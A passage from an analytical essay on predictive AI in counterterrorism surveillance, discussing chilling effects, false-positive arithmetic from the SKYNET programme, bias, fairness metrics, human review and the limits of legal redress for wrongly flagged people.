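The fear has a practical basis. Murray and Fussey (2019), in *Bulk Surveillance in the Digital Age*, imagine an official who wants to identify people who oppose a government policy. Reading everyone's messages would take considerable resources, but a quick search of retained communications data would show who was near a protest march and who had contacted an opposition group. Someone could be deterred from joining the march just by thinking that this record exists and could be searched, even if she doesn't believe an officer is reading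 her messages.

This is also a problem for Omand and Phythian, whose claim of negligible harm assumes that innocent people are unaware of the filtering. To make the search lawful, a state that followed McKendrick's advice would have a clear public law on the subject and might publish figures on how well its models work. People would then know that a machine examines their data, so the claim of negligible harm could no longer rest on their being unaware of it.

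How much people hold back is much harder to establish. McKendrick cites psychological research in which even a picture of human eyes changed behaviour. One of the studies looked at warning signs aimed at bicycle thieves, but deterring theft is very different from deterring lawful speech. She finds the history of totalitarian states compelling evidence, though she admits that nobody can separate the effect of surveillance there from the effects of other kinds of intimidation.

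For evidence from the internet, McKendrick cites a 2017 comparative study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney and a 2015 Pew Research Center report on Americans' privacy strategies after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance. She also cites Penney for the concession that nobody can predict exactly what form a chilling effect will take, or measure it. The available methods all have weaknesses. Surveys record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do. Counts of visits to sensitive web pages record behaviour, but other news events can affect them too.

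The sceptics have a reasonable case that surveillance has not caused a general collapse of free speech. Political dissent continued after Snowden's leaks in 2013, and people shared more about themselves on social media. The strongest pressure to conform may come from friends and competitors rather than the state. But these observations are weaker evidence about small groups with particular reason to fear attention, because their silence would hardly show in overall figures.

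McKendrick concluded in 2019 that future chilling effects were "definitely speculative". The technical part is no longer speculative, because ordinary language models can already process private messages in the way she expected, by summarising them, translating them and answering questions about their contents. This also weakens her comparison between machine and human readers, because a system that summarises someone's political views extracts the same information a human reader would.

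Whether machine analysis leads people to censor themselves is still uncertain. Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued in June 2026 that states increasingly use surveillance technologies and national security laws in ways that may limit lawful expression, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power in report on freedom*. Her warning is about government conduct and does not establish how many people stop speaking because of it. The Policing Project's *Bulk Data and AI* describes a February 2026 workshop that included a panel on how to quantify the intensity of state surveillance, but even a good measure of intensity would not show how surveillance affects speech.

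The uncertainty matters because McKendrick's test relies on measured performance. An agency can count the suspects its model finds, but it can't count the meetings that people decided not to attend. Weighing benefits and harms by figures will therefore tend to favour surveillance. She does say governments must anticipate the wider effects when they design legal controls, and suggests they might develop models to assess the harm to society.

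Murray and Fussey think the benefits of bulk surveillance are also hard to verify, since much of the evidence is secret. They would count effects on society in the test of necessity and restrict bulk techniques to a clearer and stricter list of serious activities. Neither change would require measuring the chilling effect first. The list might also reassure a protester more than a promise of automatic deletion, because she can read it but cannot check what the machine deleted.

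## People wrongly flagged: error, discrimination and redress

An agency can at least count some of the people its model wrongly flags, which McKendrick sees as an advantage of automated prediction. She says the problem of these false positives "may be intractable, or it may improve", but an agency could measure it and compare the result with the errors of its present methods. That comparison would need figures for how often investigators suspect the wrong people without a model, and she gives none.

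### Why rare events produce so many false positives

SKYNET, an American program that looked for terrorist couriers, analysed metadata (records of calls, without their contents) from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan. According to leaked figures McKendrick cites, the model wrongly flagged only 0.008% of people at a setting that found half of the known couriers. She applies this rate to the whole population of Pakistan, then approaching 200 million, and calculates that some 15,000 people would be wrongly identified. Applying it to the 55 million users in the dataset gives 4,400.

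The correction helps the model less than it might seem. Suppose that 1,000 of the 55 million were really couriers, which is an invented figure. The model finds 500 of them and also flags 4,400 other people, so only about one in ten of the 4,900 people on the list is a courier. The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of the population who really are couriers:

| Real couriers (invented) | Couriers found | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
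| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, the model could wrongly flag no more than 500 people for half of its flags to be right. Its false positive rate would have to fall about ninefold, from 0.008% to 0.0009%, without the model missing any more couriers.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. In the same example, SKYNET classifies about 99.99% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be slightly more accurate, because it would misclassify only the 1,000 couriers.

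A list on which one name in ten is correct is far more accurate than a random selection, in which one in 55,000 would be. McKendrick reasonably treats SKYNET as evidence that seemingly harmless data can have predictive value. The list might justify a quick check of existing records, but it would be a terrible basis for arrests.

A model's flags are much more likely to be right when it ranks people whom the authorities already know. McKendrick mentions in a footnote that before the Manchester bombing of 2017, an experimental algorithm identified the future bomber as someone to investigate more closely. Suppose an agency has files on 20,000 past suspects, of whom 50 are dangerous, and a model finds half of the 50. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, 125 times SKYNET's, about one flag in nine would be right. This is a reason to try predictive AI on existing suspects first, but it doesn't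 support her main proposal, which is to find people nobody has yet suspected.

### Too few cases to learn from

A model also needs examples to learn from, and Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) argued in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that terrorism provides too few. Attacks differ in motive, planning and execution, so attackers leave different traces. Recording more details about each person might reveal a pattern, but the model would then need more cases to learn from and would be more likely to find meaningless correlations, such as one between terrorism and shoe size. An agency could add names from watch lists to the training data, but the American lists contained many people who were no threat, and the model would learn those mistakes too.

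Verhelst and colleagues also warned that a model that does well on its training data may not do as well on the full population. Their doubts date from 2020 and can't be used to judge what current models can do. But there are so few confirmed terrorists that any model is hard to test, however capable it is.

Suppose an agency keeps 20 known terrorists out of the training data and the model then identifies ten of them. The best estimate is that it identifies half of all terrorists, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because the agency can test the model on many ordinary people, provided it assumes they are all innocent. When weighing proportionality, the agency could therefore probably measure one of the harms, the number of people wrongly flagged, more precisely than the benefit.

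### How bias gets in

McKendrick gives an example of why crude profiling fails. Using a study of Islamist terrorism in the UK between 1998 and 2015, she calculates that under 0.03% of male converts to Islam are convicted of terrorism, while over 90% of convicted terrorists come from outside that group. Police who watched every male convert would watch more than 3,300 men for each one convicted, and would still miss most of the terrorists.

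The same study found that converts made up a larger share of those implicated in terrorism than of British Muslims overall. A trait can therefore be statistically associated with terrorism but nearly useless for finding terrorists. A model trained to predict as well as possible may still use it as one signal among hundreds.

McKendrick hopes that better AI will rely on behaviour rather than religion or ethnicity, but behaviour can stand in for either. She mentions assumptions based on travel to certain countries. A trip to Pakistan may be training for an attack, but it is far more often a visit to grandparents. Deleting religion from the data does not solve this, because AI can infer someone's religion from location data or browser searches, as Privacy International (2025) points out in a submission to the UN.

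Training data can be biased even if every record in it is true. If two communities have the same rate of terrorist involvement but police have investigated one ten times as intensively, that community will supply many more of the known cases, and a model trained on those cases will learn to flag similar people. The model's predictions can then reinforce the bias. McKendrick cites research on PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen. It directs police to an area, and their presence makes the program more likely to class that area as a hotspot. A counterterrorism model could do the same with people if the agency investigated those the model flagged and trained the next version on the findings.

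### Can testing make a model fair?

To address bias, McKendrick proposes measuring a model's performance separately for different groups and modifying the model where the results are unequal. She thinks earlier testing could have prevented problems like those of COMPAS, software that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. A 2016 ProPublica analysis found that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, while white defendants were twice as likely as black defendants to be wrongly rated low risk.

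This kind of testing has an advantage over trusting human judgment, because an officer's prejudices are much harder to measure. But "equal performance" has several definitions, and a model usually cannot meet all of them at once.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. A model finds 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each group. By both measures, it treats the groups equally. It flags 500 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 people in group B, 40 of them wrongly. But it wrongly flags 20% of the 500 people in group A who will not reoffend, compared with 5% of the 800 in group B, so people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

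The general relation is:

false positive rate = recall × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. If two groups have different base rates, a model that finds some real cases but also flags some people wrongly must differ between them in recall, precision or false positive rate. Somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. More data or a better model can shrink that inequality, but it disappears only if the model flags nobody wrongly or the base rates are equal.

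The base rates for terrorism are also unknown. An agency knows how many people courts have convicted from each community, but that number partly reflects whom the police investigated. The agency also cannot compare recall between groups with confidence, because the 20 test cases above, split between four communities, leave five for each. It could measure false positive rates by group reasonably well, and innocent people have most reason to care about those rates. The British government hoped that the looser rules on datasets it introduced in 2024 would help agencies train models to avoid bias, but even with a larger dataset, agencies would still have to choose which measure of fairness to use.

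McKendrick concedes that there is "no unified or agreed way of ensuring that a model is fair". She is less careful when she suggests that an agency might allay concerns about racial profiling by publishing a fall in the number of searches. Her example is a model that considers travel patterns, payment methods and signs of unease, and halves the number of passengers airport staff search. That fall should not allay concerns, because a minority's share of searches could rise at the same time. Suppose staff used to search 1,000 people a month, 300 of them from an ethnic minority, and now search 500, 280 of them from that minority. The minority's share has risen from 30% to 56%. Passengers would need the figures for each group.

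Critics doubt that better testing is enough. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory and prone to misleading results (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). Privacy International recommends fairness-aware machine learning, but it also cites the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who says states should not allow uses of AI that inherently conflict with the ban on discrimination. On that view, an agency should decide whether a system is acceptable at all before deciding how to balance the errors.

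### Possibility and proof

McKendrick's main protection for a wrongly flagged person is that a human must make any decision to intervene, because a model's output is always "possibility rather than proof". She is responding to a fear that governments will lower their standards because "the computer said so".

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has said that an AI assessment alone should not be the basis for reasonable suspicion, because such predictions are probabilistic. Privacy International repeated the point at a UN event in March 2026.

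A stronger reason for the rule than probability is that an officer can question an informer about what he saw. A flag may show only that someone's phone use resembles that of past couriers, and perhaps nobody can explain which similarities led to it. Probability alone is a weak reason, since a witness or an informer may also be wrong nine times in ten.

The rule also leaves a large gap between looking at a file and making an arrest. McKendrick says that human attention may "authorize and direct" further activity, and in her conclusion she proposes using prediction to decide who should be subject to more intrusive surveillance. In practice, the model's output would then largely serve as the grounds for suspicion. A person could have her messages read for months because of a statistical resemblance, even if no one treated the flag as proof.

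A human reviewer may catch the mistake first, but if she sees only the phone records that the model used, she may be unable to tell a courier from a taxi driver. To tell them apart, she needs more information about the person, so clearing an innocent man means intruding further on his privacy. At one working day per person, checking the 4,900 people flagged in the SKYNET example would occupy about 22 analysts for a year. Analysts also have an incentive to be cautious, because they will face an inquiry if they dismiss a future bomber but will probably never hear about it if they keep a harmless person under watch.

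McKendrick notes that people cannot double-check a task such as matching behaviour across millions of examples, and that the quality of human oversight depends on training and on how a system presents its results. She calls for "in-depth, system-specific consideration" of how to provide that oversight. One of her conditions is that the model be validated. Agencies should arguably validate the reviewers for the same reason, for instance by adding known false positives to their cases and counting how many they reject.

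McKendrick's one example of a real list is from Chicago, where police started a program in 2013 to identify vulnerable individuals. She says a highly critical evaluation of the program focused on the poor quality of the interventions rather than on the predictions. People carried out those interventions, so the evaluation counts against relying too much on human involvement.

### Why a wrongly flagged person can rarely complain

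A person has to know about a flag to challenge it. Someone an agency only watches will probably never find out, and someone officers keep stopping at airports may guess but cannot prove it. Ben Saul, the current UN Special Rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, makes the same point about automated profiling in an interview described in Oostrom-Kwok's *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters*.

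McKendrick admits that the opacity of these methods makes legal guarantees of redress hard to invoke. Agencies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a terrorist who learned why a model flagged him could change his behaviour. But Privacy International notes that opacity also comes from trade secrets, deliberate design choices and officials' lack of technical expertise, and none of these protects an investigation.

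Data protection law offers limited redress. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of redress over fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. McKendrick objects that the regulation exempts government agencies and that it is unclear how much human involvement stops a decision from being fully automated. She does not discuss Part 4 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which sets separate rules for the intelligence services. Part 4 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but it permits those that the law requires or authorises, and the services can also claim a national security exemption.

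McKendrick's main safeguard, requiring a human to make the decision, could leave wrongly flagged people with fewer legal rights unless the law let them challenge the prediction itself. The special rights over automated decisions apply only to fully automated ones, so they would not cover a decision made by an official, even if the official had simply approved what the model suggested.

That leaves the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the UK intelligence services. McKendrick takes its rulings against the government as a sign of independence. Critics say that it offers limited redress, depends on trust in government institutions and is hard for the public to use. Some of its proceedings are secret. When complaints fail, the tribunal tells complainants only that it has not ruled in their favour, so they cannot tell whether the services watched them lawfully or did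 not watch them.

McKendrick considers the tribunal a compromise that many people think fair. It may be fair for ordinary surveillance, but it was not designed to deal with false positives. An agency can follow every rule, use a well-tested model and still flag thousands of innocent people. A tribunal that asks whether the agency acted lawfully may find nothing wrong, even though a flagged person's record is mistaken and still affects them.

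Mistakes can also spread from one country to another. *Just Security's Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable For Their Use*, an article by staff of Privacy International and the campaign group Statewatch, warns that states increasingly share watch lists without any effective means of redress. A correction in one country may not reach the others. The article cites the UN's own sanctions list for Al-Qaeda and the Taliban as a better model, with an independent ombudsperson who advises on adding and removing names. Governments have accepted some independent review of that list, even though listings can rest on secret intelligence.

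### Regulate or refrain

Saul set out his view in a position paper launched in New York in October 2025. A panel that included GCHQ's director of legal affairs discussed it at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026. The event's concept note, the Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), warns that many systems are unproven in real conditions and that their promoters may overstate the benefits. It says states must not use systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

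Saul and McKendrick propose fairly similar remedies, including specific legal frameworks and human control. Saul also wants independent regulators with technical expertise, and algorithms explainable enough for people to complain and obtain a remedy. In the position paper, as Just Security quotes it, he sees promise in the current approach to regulation, but only if states do not exempt too much of their security, policing and border work. The EU's AI Act already exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

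Privacy International goes further: it believes that some of the risks "cannot be adequately mitigated", and that governments should not even design AI for counterterrorism until they have shown they can comply with human rights law. McKendrick would allow experiments on historical data, which could produce better evidence about error rates, but the public would have to accept some intrusion before that evidence exists.

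Both approaches put the burden of proof on the state. But an agency that met McKendrick's standards could still leave thousands of innocent people under suspicion without their knowledge, and publishing its error rate would not give them a way to clear their names. Privacy International and Saul therefore have the stronger case on redress. This does not justify banning every predictive system, because one that only changes the order in which existing files are reviewed does an innocent person far less harm than one that puts new people under surveillance.

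International law is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Vestner (2026) finds in *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* that it is still not clear enough how human rights law governs these uses of AI. UN member states could have addressed AI when they reviewed their global counterterrorism strategy in July 2026, but they managed only to carry over the 2023 text (Saul, 2026, *A House Divided*).
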